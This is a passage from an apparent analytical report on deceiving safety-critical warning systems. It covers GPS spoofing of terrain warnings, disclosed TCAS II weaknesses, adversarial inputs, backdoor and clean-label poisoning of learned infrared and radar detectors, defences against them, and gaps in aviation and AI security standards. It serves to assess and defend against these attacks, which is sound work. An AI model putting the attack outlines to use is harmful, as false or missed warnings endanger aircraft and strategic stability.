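Most airliners carry a terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warns the pilots to climb if a collision is near. A false GPS position can make the system locate the aircraft beside a mountain that is actually hundreds of kilometres away. The system then gives an urgent warning with no terrain nearby, even though every part of it is working as designed.

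CANSO's *GNSS Spoofing and Jamming* (2024) reported that crews were deliberately switching off terrain warning systems to prevent false alarms, "undoing decades of progress" against accidents in which a sound aircraft flies into the ground. A paper for ICAO's assembly also reported that crews had disregarded true warnings. Defence Secretary Brown had worried about the same effect after the false missile alarms of 1980.

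The effects can outlast the false signal. A receiver may take more than 30 minutes to recover, and CANSO reported that some needed new hardware. Some receivers also kept a false time or date after the aircraft had left the area. According to ICAO's paper, such an aircraft may be unable to log in to data networks whose security checks, though sound, depend on the correct time. A missile warning network could have the same weakness if it used time stamps to reject old messages and set its clocks by satellite signals. A spoofer might then cause it to discard genuine warnings.

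### Why regulators hesitated to count spoofing in safety analysis

The joint committee's December 2024 discussion shows the difficulty of including a deliberate act in a calculation designed for accidents. Schwindt explained that safety assessments treated a wrong GPS signal as extremely rare. Willm replied that in some areas the likelihood of spoofing might be as high as one, meaning certain. Schwindt warned that assessing it that way could ground the aircraft.

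Suppose, as an illustration, that a false GPS position leads to disaster only if an independent altitude check also fails, and that engineers put the chance of each at 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The chance of both is then 1 in 10 billion, which meets the FAA's target of about 1 in a billion for a catastrophic failure. On a route where spoofing is certain, disaster depends only on the altitude check failing, so its chance rises to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. That is 10,000 times the target, even though the aircraft is the same.

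Cyrille Rosay of EASA preferred to keep aircraft out of areas where GPS was unreliable, while Mike Tumminelli of Gulfstream wanted to make aircraft more resilient. A missile warning system cannot avoid such areas, because it has to watch the places where an opponent is active. The committee was blunter in its notes for the IUEI section of ER-042 than in the discussion, calling satellite navigation "no longer trusted", putting the probability of exploitation at one and rating the threat as high. These were drafting notes, and EUROCAE's public description of the finished report does not mention satellite navigation. EASA's distinction between jamming and spoofing is also blurry, since, as Berz noted, a spoofed signal can simply stop a receiver from working.

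Other bodies worked on the receivers and the transmitters. ICAO had asked RTCA and EUROCAE about improving resistance to interference well before the surge. According to ICAO (2024), one replied in 2015 that a common requirement would be difficult to write and that defining the threat was sensitive. The other promised to address spoofing in its new equipment standards "to the extent practicable". Both have since published receiver standards, including DO-384 and DO-401, that support better resistance. Adoption will be slow, because an airliner typically flies for 30 years and, according to Berz, gets at most one minor electronics upgrade in that time.

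The FAA issued a safety alert to operators and manufacturers on 25 January 2024. In a March 2026 briefing, ICAO (2026) presented text urging states not to jam or spoof signals in ways that affect civil aviation, and to warn air traffic authorities before military operations that might do so. Such appeals may work when the interference isn't aimed at airliners, but an opponent trying to deceive a missile warning sensor has no reason to give notice.

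The next chance to change the methods themselves is a full revision of DO-356A. The committee decided on the revision in September 2025 and scheduled publication for March 2029 (RTCA, 2025), more than five years after the surge in interference began. Civil aviation could observe thousands of incidents a day while its committees debated the wording, but a missile warning agency might observe none before the first serious one.

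### False aircraft on a collision warning display

The collision-avoidance system TCAS II, another airborne warning device, has the same kind of weakness. It sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply and, if a collision seems close, tells the pilots to climb or descend.

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed two weaknesses that academic and government researchers had found in the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS II. The first allows an attacker with suitable radio equipment to send false positions, which makes non-existent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger an instruction to manoeuvre. The second affects aircraft with older transponders. An attacker posing as a ground station can turn the system's sensitivity down to its lowest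 setting, which stops it from giving instructions. The equivalents in missile warning are a false alarm and a missed detection. CISA gave the second weakness the higher severity score.

Both attacks worked in a laboratory, but CISA thought them unlikely elsewhere because they need very specific conditions. Airlines can remove the second weakness by fitting a newer transponder or collision-avoidance system. CISA had no remedy for the first. Any aircraft must be able to answer any other, so the replies carry no proof of who sent them, and adding that proof would mean changing equipment across the world's fleets.

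The definition of IUEI fits this case better than it fits a radar echo. A transponder reply is a digital message, so a false one is forged data, and the command to lower the sensitivity is an unauthorised use of an aircraft interface. CISA published both weaknesses as cybersecurity vulnerabilities, although an attacker can exploit them without entering a network. Under international rules, pilots must normally follow a TCAS instruction even when an air traffic controller contradicts it. They have only seconds to do so, which leaves them little chance to find out whether the other aircraft exists.

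## How easily are learned detectors deceived?

An attacker who puts a false aircraft on a TCAS II display exploits rules that engineers wrote down, whereas engineers usually cannot list the rules a learned detector applies. Since 2013, researchers have shown that small, calculated changes to an input can make such a program give the wrong answer. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary photographs. Fewer studies cover infrared cameras and radar, and very few of those involve anything that looks like a missile seen from orbit.

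### What an adversarial input is

Let *x* be a scene, stored as a grid of pixel values, and let *y* be the correct answer, "launch" or "no launch". Let *L* be the loss, a number that is large when the detector's answer is wrong. An adversarial input is *x* + δ, where the change δ is the solution to this problem:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The solution pushes the detector towards a false alarm when the correct answer is "no launch" and towards a missed detection when it is "launch". The limit ε keeps the change small and is commonly set to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, or about 3%.

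An attacker who has a copy of the network can solve the problem approximately with the same calculus that trained it. Training calculates how the loss depends on each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it, while the attacker calculates how the loss depends on each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

Small changes to an image can deceive a network largely because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 16,384 pixels (a 128 × 128 image), and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 16,384 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 4.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04, 128 times less. A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it often behaves much like one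 when the changes to its input are small.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST also known as AI 100-2, mentions another possible explanation. Networks may rely on patterns that help them sort ordinary images but mean nothing to a person. An attacker could then reverse such a pattern without changing anything a person would notice.

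### What the attacker knows and when the attack happens

NIST's guide classifies attacks partly by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its training data. Researchers assume this to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent methods that use such queries often succeed with fewer than 1,000 of them. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

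An attacker who cannot query a detector can build a substitute, find inputs that fool it and hope that they also fool the real one. This often works, because different networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. It is the most relevant case for missile warning, since outsiders cannot query a warning centre's detector. The closest they could come would be to launch a rocket and watch how the other side reacts.

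NIST also distinguishes attacks on a finished detector from attacks on its training.

| Class | When | What the attacker does | Possible effect on missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Alters the input | A false alarm or a missed launch |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Corrupts enough data to degrade the detector generally | Errors on many kinds of event |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Corrupts data that affect a few chosen cases | One kind of launch goes unreported |
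| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Teaches the detector a trigger, then presents it | Errors only when the trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | Training | Alters the network's parameters | Any of the effects above |
| Privacy attack | Usually in use | Extracts training data or details of the model | Knowledge that helps with evasion |

Adversarial inputs are a form of evasion attack. NIST's guide contrasts machine learning security as a whole with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. The machine learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proof, so nobody can calculate the chance of deceiving a learned detector as they can the chance of guessing a 128-bit message tag.

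### Experiments on infrared cameras

Research on deceiving infrared detectors began with people and vehicles at close range. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trace the methods from heat-emitting bulbs in 2021 to patterned clothing in 2022 and simple patches in 2023. They also attacked four detector designs on 4,200 road images containing people, cars and other objects. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and could change every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

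Average precision combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The four detectors scored between 71 and 87 on unaltered images and between 10 and 18 under one standard attack. Random noise reduced their scores only to between 41 and 61. The attack digitally altered stored images. Someone who could edit a warning satellite's images this way would already have broken into the network and could insert a false track directly.

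Physical attacks are closer to sensor deception because the attacker changes the object rather than the image. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a patch that alters how strongly a surface emits heat. The patch cut the average precision of a widely used detector, YOLOv5, from 98.28% to 37.77% on a test set. Its size and its thermal contrast with the surroundings mattered most. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports hiding people from infrared detectors in both digital and physical tests. It also criticises earlier studies for inconsistent evaluation methods, so ranking attacks by their published success rates would be unwise.

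*CDUPatch* (2025) is the most relevant of these studies to cross-checking one sensor with another. It used a single patch to hide vehicles from detectors that combined visible and infrared images. The patch worked in the real world on a detector other than the one used to develop it, most reliably at viewing angles of up to 50 degrees. The two cameras were not independent, because a surface's colour affects both how it looks and how much it warms up. An infrared satellite and a radar have less in common physically than two cameras do, but an opponent would look for ways to exploit what they do share.

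*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) also describes a query attack, this time in the near-infrared, the band just beyond visible light, where cameras mostly record reflected light instead of heat. The attacker could choose which wrong answer the program gave and needed up to 65% fewer queries than earlier methods.

### Experiments on radar and satellite images

Most published attacks on learned radar programs concern synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A SAR satellite or aircraft combines echoes received at many points along its path into a detailed picture of the ground. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attacker who places four metal reflectors on and around a military vehicle. The attacker knew the recognition network completely but did not know the radar's viewing angle. The network misidentified the vehicle in 69.1% of cases.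 The team acknowledges that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, also criticise earlier SAR attacks for ignoring physical constraints. They propose an attack that resembles electronic jamming, but claim only that it has the potential to work outside a computer. Missile warning radars mainly measure the distance, direction and speed of objects that appear as points, so even a working attack on SAR images would be weak evidence about these radars.

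However, Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find SAR images hard to read, so analysts depend on the program, and an attacker has less need to make the change look innocent. This also applies to missile warning, because an infrared dot seen from geostationary orbit is no easier to judge by eye.

An experiment on satellite images shows how a false alarm can cause a miss. Some observation satellites use a learned program to detect cloud and send only clear images to the ground. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) added a calculated pattern to images of cloudless scenes, which caused the program to classify them as cloudy. A real satellite could discard a clear image because of that error. The pattern was digital, and the target was a broad area of sky or ground instead of a point.

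### How far this reaches a missile plume

In most of these experiments the target covers many pixels, so a patch can show the detector a shape or texture. From geostationary orbit, one infrared pixel covers a large area, and a missile appears as a dot that spreads over a few pixels only because the telescope blurs it. Hot and cold areas on the missile or around its exhaust merge into one brightness. An opponent could still affect the dot's brightness, colour, timing and movement, but conventional detection programs use those features too.

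The closest public work on learned detectors does not test them against an attacker. *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* (Stumpp, Byrne and George, 2023) used images generated with an Air Force simulator, because real missile warning data are not public. Each image was 128 × 128 pixels, simulated the view from geostationary orbit and contained one target. After training and testing on a set of 161,000 images, the best networks consistently found more than 80% of the targets with few false alarms. Published attacks on this kind of detector are hard to find, though governments may have tested such attacks in secret.

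| Study | What the detector read | What the attacker knew | Where the attack took place | Main difference from missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Infrared road scenes | Everything | Stored images | The attacker edits the image itself |
| *CDUPatch* | Vehicles in visible light and infrared | A different detector | Real world | The camera can see the patch's pattern |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* | Near-infrared images | Answers to queries | Stored images and real world | A warning centre does not answer queries |
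| Lemeire and colleagues | Radar pictures of vehicles | Everything except the viewing angle | Simulation | A warning radar sees points, not pictures |
| Stumpp and colleagues | Simulated infrared dots seen from orbit | No attacker | Simulation | The target is right, but nobody tried to deceive the detector |

Attackers have had more trouble with small targets. *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a new attack method because existing ones worked poorly on them. Small-target detectors can still be unreliable, because a dim target leaves little margin for any disturbance, whether natural or deliberate. According to *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023), a detector trained on normal data "basically fails" on noisy images.

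### Poisoned training data

Poisoning avoids the problem of the tiny dot because the attacker can act years before the launch. A detector with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it can pass every test that lacks the trigger. In *Detecting and Tracking Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, Law, Gliponeo and colleagues (2023) reviewed public research on detecting weapons that glide at more than five times the speed of sound. They call poisoning a realistic and immediate threat to small-target detection, and consider backdoors underexplored. They are concerned partly because suitable data are sensitive and scarce. The two public image sets they examined did not appear to contain any fast-moving targets.

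In clean-label poisoning, an attacker supplies training examples that somebody else labels honestly. A country could do this through the missile tests it allows others to watch. If all those tests shared some incidental feature that its wartime launches would lack, the defender would correctly label each test as a launch, but the network might learn to depend on that feature. Simulated data reduce this dependence, although the people who build the simulator also need information about foreign missiles.

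Regular retraining gives attackers another way to deceive a detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial plants where engineers retrain attack detectors on recent readings as the equipment ages. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector treats a later attack as normal.

Engineers can protect the archive with access controls and records of where each item came from, but these measures do not help if the archive holds an accurate recording of an event the opponent staged. Removing unusual examples works best when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data, and less well when the corrupted examples are few and subtle.

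Another defence is to train many networks on separate slices of the data and take a vote. Suppose there are 101 slices, and 80 networks vote "launch" while 21 vote "no launch". Each corrupted record falls into only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. An opponent would have to change 30 votes to reverse the result, which means corrupting at least 30 records. However, each network learns from only about 1% of the data, which is a serious loss when recordings of real launches are scarce.

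### Adversarial training and its price

NIST's guide names three defences against evasion that have held up comparatively well: adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing.

In adversarial training, engineers attack the detector during training and teach it to give the correct answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues added a rule from physics. The brightness of a person or a car in an infrared image changes with the weather, but which of the two is brighter changes less often. Their method gives more weight to training images where the detector gets such relations wrong. The results below show the average precision of the YOLO-v8 detector on road scenes.

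| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| An established form of adversarial training | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| Best version using physical knowledge | 73.9 | 70.6 |

The gain is large but not uniform. On another set of road images, the best version scored 63.6 without an attack and 47.1 under one of the other attacks. These figures are for attacks that researchers already knew. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

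Even the best version reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 7.7 points. In missile warning, that loss would occur every day, but the benefit only during an attack. The centre in the earlier illustration expected 0.1 natural false alarms a year and 0.02 deliberate ones. If robust training halved the deliberate part but raised the natural part by a fifth, the total would rise from 0.12 to 0.13. If a war brought ten deception attempts a year instead of one in ten years, the same training would cut the total from 2.1 to 1.12. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends on the number of attempts.

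### Proofs for small changes

Formal verification tries to prove that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the detector's output. One method tracks the range of values each part of the network could take. If one pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6 and another is between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the detector reports a launch only when that difference exceeds 0.6, it cannot give a false alarm for any of these inputs.

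In a large network, this range calculation becomes too pessimistic. If the program subtracts the first pixel from itself, the answer is always 0, but the calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. An exact method avoids them by checking which of the network's switch-like units are on or off. With only 50 undecided units, there are about 1.1 million billion combinations. Efficient programs rule out most of them without checking each one, but Vassilev and colleagues still list poor scaling, heavy computation and the limited range of supported operations as weaknesses.

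Randomized smoothing scales better because it treats the detector as a sealed box. Engineers make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each and take the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the detector gives the winning answer with probability *p*, a theorem guarantees that this answer stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius:

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

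A share *p* of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. Raising *p* to 0.9999 increases the radius only to 0.93.

The radius measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. Spread evenly over a 128 × 128 image, a total change of 0.58 allows each pixel to change by little more than one step out of 255. An attack that changed every pixel by 8 steps, the limit in Zhao and colleagues' tests, would produce a total change of about 4.0, or about seven times the radius.

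Engineers also have to estimate *p*. To be 99.9% confident that it is at least 0.99, they need 688 noisy copies that all give the same answer. Law and colleagues ran one small-target detector at 20 to 25 images a second on an ordinary graphics card, so 688 copies would take about half a minute. That exceeds the five-second limit in the Defense Innovation Unit's request, although a ground station could divide the work among many processors.

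### Why a pixel limit does not cover a false plume

These proofs cover only small changes to a natural scene, and an opponent's false plume need not stay within that limit. If a fire brightens nine pixels by 0.5 each, the altered scene is a Euclidean distance of 1.5 from the original, well outside the certified radius of 0.58, so the guarantee does not apply.

Increasing the radius could mean certifying that the detector misses real missiles. Suppose a faint missile adds 0.2 to each of four pixels, a total change of 0.4. If engineers certified that the detector reports nothing for any scene within 0.58 of an empty one, they would also certify that it misses this missile. A change of 0.4 is usually meaningless in a photograph of a car, but it may be the whole signal in an image of a dim dot. The smoothing noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, would also be larger than the 0.2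 that the missile adds to each pixel.

The proof does not help against a decoy that produces exactly the same pixels as a missile. No program that reads only those pixels can tell the two apart, whether it learned its rules or an engineer wrote them.

### Reasons for doubt, and the replies

There are physical reasons to doubt that learned detectors are easily deceived. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that attacks based on printed textures do not transfer directly to infrared cameras, because hot and cold materials cannot reproduce the texture. Distance makes such attacks harder still. IQT, an investment body with ties to US intelligence agencies, found that patches may fool a program analysing overhead images but are themselves easy to spot.

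This is a strong argument against patches on a missile seen from orbit, but a weaker defence of the detector in general. The near-infrared study includes a program that detects its attack, scoring up to 99% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false positives, but the program was designed for that one attack. Such programs are also less useful when attacks are rare. If one caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary events, then at 100,000 events a year it would raise about 1,000 false positives alongside a handful of real detections, and operators would soon start ignoring it.

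Sceptics also argue that an opponent cannot download an American warning detector, query it or easily obtain the recordings that trained it. Attacks developed on a substitute network are less dependable than those developed on the real one. But an opponent may steal the detector, and even without it, a state has far better data on its own missiles than any country that watches them from orbit. It can therefore judge more accurately which of its launches will look unusual to a foreign detector.

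A warning system also examines a series of images. *Probing Deep into Temporal Profile* (2025) describes a detector that follows each pixel's brightness over time and finds dim targets better than methods that examine images for shape. If a deception fools a detector on 80% of individual images and the errors are independent, it will fool the detector on ten images in a row only about 11% of the time. But the same physical object is present in every image, so a deception that works once may work again, and if it always did, the figure would stay at 80%. *CDUPatch* offers some evidence that deceptions can keep working, since its vehicles stayed hidden as the angle and background changed. A detector that tracks a plume's movement and brightness over time would be harder to deceive, because the deceiver would have to imitate a whole flight instead of a single image.

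Finally, real attackers may rarely use mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial program that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 images that the program marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. This suggests that elaborate laboratory attacks are a poor guide to what an opponent will do, but it does not make the detector safer, because a crude decoy needs to imitate only the features that the network happens to use. If engineers do not know which features those are, they cannot say how crude the decoy could be.

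## Do the standards for machine learning cover deceptive inputs?

Under DO-178C, developers trace every piece of code to a requirement and run every statement in a test. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains why these checks reveal little about a learned detector. Nobody can trace a neural network's numerical weights to individual requirements. Almost any input exercises the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage without showing how the network will treat the next input.

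Committees in aviation, industrial safety and computer security have been writing separate documents for machine learning. Several of these documents list adversarial inputs and corrupted training data as threats. Their public texts contain no requirement specifically for false signals or decoys that reach the system through its own sensor.

### The aviation standard for learned software

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard, to be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, will apply to equipment on aircraft and in air traffic control. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the standard's seventh draft, from August 2025.

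The draft standard covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, but only for models that stop learning before they enter service. Manufacturers must first assess how severe a failure would be, and may use the standard only if the result is DAL C or lower. A false missile warning that could lead to nuclear retaliation would count as catastrophic on the aviation scale, which means DAL A, so the standard would not apply. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar limit in EASA's initial policy. They add that a manufacturer cannot claim a lower level just because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

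The limit gives some indirect protection against deception, because an opponent who fools a low-level function should be able to do only limited harm. But manufacturers set the level by considering how a function might fail on one aircraft, and an opponent might deceive the same function on many aircraft at once.

The committee listed information security as "out of scope" for the first issue. Sensors, graphics processors and data links that support the model "are treated as random hardware", so they contribute to risk only through their failure rate. A sensor that accurately measures a false echo has not failed, so it adds nothing to that rate.

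The committee treats the finished model as ordinary software, which is qualified if and only if it is correct. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds. A detector that meets its agreed average error rate therefore counts as correct, even if an opponent can produce the scenes that fool it.

### A protest from the aircraft industry

Eighteen months before that presentation, American manufacturers had asked the committee to cover deliberate attacks. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) criticized the standards work for addressing unintentional errors but not attacks. Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace, who later argued in the RTCA committee that spoofing manipulates data, chaired the subcommittee responsible for the paper. The working group also included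 engineers from Honeywell and Northrop Grumman.

The association argued that DO-178C, DO-326A and DO-356A might help to secure a learned program on the aircraft but could not protect the data and computers used to train it. It found no protection against data poisoning in existing guidance. It also named two less familiar attacks. In one, the attacker extracts the deployed model and studies it to influence later training. In the other, the attacker creates conditions in which the system never uses the model. In a warning centre, the equivalent would be an event that a filter discards before it reaches the learned detector.

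The manufacturers wanted the first issue to cover protection against these threats, because regulators could not approve a product without evidence that it was secure. Their warning that certification "may be impossible" without such guidance seems too strong for low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is rated DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. This is a much easier case than a warning detector, since bad advice has little effect if the pilot ignores it.

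The committee approved a subgroup on information security in July 2025, after SAE members had already voted on a draft and submitted about 1,800 comments. The subgroup's first task was to find gaps in existing security guidance. The working group's public page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the planned result as an "assessment of information security concerns". This will be a report rather than a standard, so it may advise manufacturers but will not by itself set requirements.

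The first issue of ED-324 has not appeared. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gave the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page now gives 31 December 2026 for both the standard and the security report. Even if both are published on time, the requirements for machine learning and the assessment of attacks will be in separate documents, and the committee will still have to decide which security findings to include in a later issue.

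### EASA's objectives for attacks on learned systems

EASA went further in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024), which is guidance for early applicants. Under its three information security objectives, applicants should identify the security risks that machine learning adds, document how they will reduce them, and check that the measures work.

The first objective covers evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker studies a model through queries. EASA says oracle attacks can be used to copy a model or to prepare for evasion or poisoning. To check the measures, EASA suggests a technique called STRIP, in which the tester lays other images over a suspect input and sees whether the network's answer changes. The added images should make an ordinary object harder to recognise, but a hidden trigger may keep producing the same answer, which suggests that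 someone has planted a backdoor.

EASA knows of no widely recognised protection against deceptive inputs that has proved effective in every case, and it expects protection to weaken faster than in conventional aviation equipment. It therefore wants learned systems to fail "safely and securely" when they meet an unforeseen attack. That is hard to apply to missile warning, which has no safe default.

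For its objective on evasion, EASA describes an attacker who looks for small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output. A fire that imitates a rocket plume is not a small change, so it falls outside this description. EASA builds its objectives on the airworthiness guidance for intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), so the dispute over whether a radiated false signal is an attack also applies to learned systems.

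Poisoning raises a similar difficulty, because EASA defines it as an attack in which someone "alters data" to change the program's behaviour. A state that stages a misleading missile test alters no data, so a recording of the test would pass the separate checks EASA wants on the accuracy, completeness and labelling of training data.

Other parts of EASA's paper could help against deception even though they concern accidents. Applicants who rely on two independent components should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. Engineers can measure the correlation on natural scenes, though an opponent may find scenes that fool both components. Applicants should also record data in service and set thresholds that show whether their design assumptions still hold. This monitoring might expose a long campaign of false scenes but would help little against a single attack.

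EASA has begun turning this guidance into rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act, intended to support specific aviation domains first and others later. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the key subjects, and reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation.

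The third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026, added reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation that needs no person present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a regulators' conference that September, EASA (2026) arranged its framework under AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. The paper listed cyber threats, along with data drift and misuse, among the questions about monitoring a system in service. The existing security rule for large aeroplanes still applies, so EASA has not necessarily dropped its security objectives. But the paper suggests that EASA, like the ED-324 committee, sees attacks mainly as a matter for information security specialists.

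### Classes of AI in industrial safety

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has almost nothing on AI. Its table of software design techniques recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The third edition, still in draft, sorts AI software into classes, as does ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI.

The classes in TR 5469 depend on how well engineers can justify the technology:

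| Class | What engineers can show |
|---|---|
| I | Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would make up the difference |
| III | Engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods |

A small model might belong to Class I if an engineer can inspect every decision it makes. A large neural network that reads infrared images would be Class II at best, because engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements. Its class could also depend on whether an opponent is trying to deceive it. Extra testing on natural scenes might be enough to justify using the network where only accidental errors are a concern, but no method yet guarantees correct answers for every scene an opponent could create.

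TR 5469 separately grades how a system uses AI. The most demanding grade is for AI that can make automated decisions within a safety function. A lower grade is for AI that works inside the safety system without making such decisions, for example by helping to diagnose faults. The Defense Innovation Unit's request would allow alerts either to support analysts or to drive automated workflows, so the same software could receive different grades depending on its use.

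ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses adversarial inputs as one of several risk factors, alongside changes in the environment and a lack of transparency, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and the IEC have been preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, with requirements, guidance and worked examples, but it covers security only in general terms. The third edition of IEC 61508 also leaves the detail to other standards, so the three documents together identify deception as a hazard without explaining how to deal with it.

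### General security standards for AI

Three documents from outside aviation and industrial safety deal with attacks on AI of any kind. ISO and the IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 in 2025. According to its public scope, it offers organisations that develop or use AI guidance on the consequences of AI-specific security threats and on how to detect and reduce them.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published EN 304 223 around the start of 2026. The standard requires developers to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and to protect training data. It grew out of a British government code of practice and groups its requirements under 13 principles that run from design to disposal. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) classifies attacks as poisoning, input attack and evasion, backdoors, and reverse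 engineering.

The third document, prEN 18282, is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a sales page that lists a date in January 2027, gives a scope that includes poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, and "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The wording closely follows that of the AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

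None of these public texts distinguishes an input sent through a network from one that arrives through a lens or an antenna. A patterned patch that hides a car from an infrared detector is an input designed to cause a mistake, so prEN 18282 would cover it on a natural reading. EN 304 223 is broad enough to include it too.

The case that the standards cover decoys and false echoes is weaker. If a decoy produces the same pixels as a missile and the detector reports a launch, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the model made no mistake, because it gave the answer its developers trained it to give. ISO/IEC 27090 is even harder to apply here, because it covers threats specific to AI, and a false echo can also fool a hand-coded radar program.

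The usual protective measures also work better against digital attacks than physical ones. Access controls and query limits make a detector harder to steal or study, which would hinder an opponent designing a patch but would not stop one who already had a convincing decoy.

prEN 18282 may offer more, since its scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a chosen security goal. A warning agency could use such criteria to hold each deception technique to a maximum success rate, but it would have to set the rate itself.

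### Coverage by document

In the table below, "covered" means that a document sets requirements or objectives for a hazard, and "mentioned" means that it names the hazard or uses words broad enough to include it. "Excluded" means that its scope leaves the hazard out, and "absent" means that the public text does not deal with it. Most of these standards must be bought or are still in draft, so the entries for ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282, TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508 are based on public scope statements and summaries, and those for ED-324 on the committee's presentation.

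| Document | Random failure | Design fault | Network intrusion | Radiated false signal | Misleading real object | Pattern aimed at the learned detector | Corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Excluded: software only | Covered: up to 71 objectives | Absent: left to DO-326B | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IEC 61508, 2010 and draft third edition | Covered: failure rates for each SIL | Covered: techniques for each SIL | Mentioned: refers to IEC 62443 | Mentioned: "malevolent" action | Mentioned: same words | Mentioned: same words | Mentioned: same words |
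| DO-326B and DO-356A | Excluded: left to safety analysis | Covered for security measures only | Covered: threat scenarios | Disputed: forged data included, electromagnetic disturbance excluded | Excluded: not an electronic interaction | Absent: no guidance on learned models | Absent: no protection, according to the manufacturers |
| IEC 62443 | Mentioned: loss of power | Covered for security flaws only | Covered: 51 system requirements | Absent: requirements protect the network | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: integrity of stored data |
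| ED-324/ARP6983, August 2025 draft | Mentioned: sensors treated as random hardware | Covered: up to DAL C | Excluded: security out of scope | Excluded, if it counts as a security matter | Absent | Excluded: security out of scope | Excluded if deliberate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Mentioned: AI hardware | Covered: classes and added methods | Mentioned: general considerations | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: adversarial inputs as a risk factor | Mentioned: general considerations |
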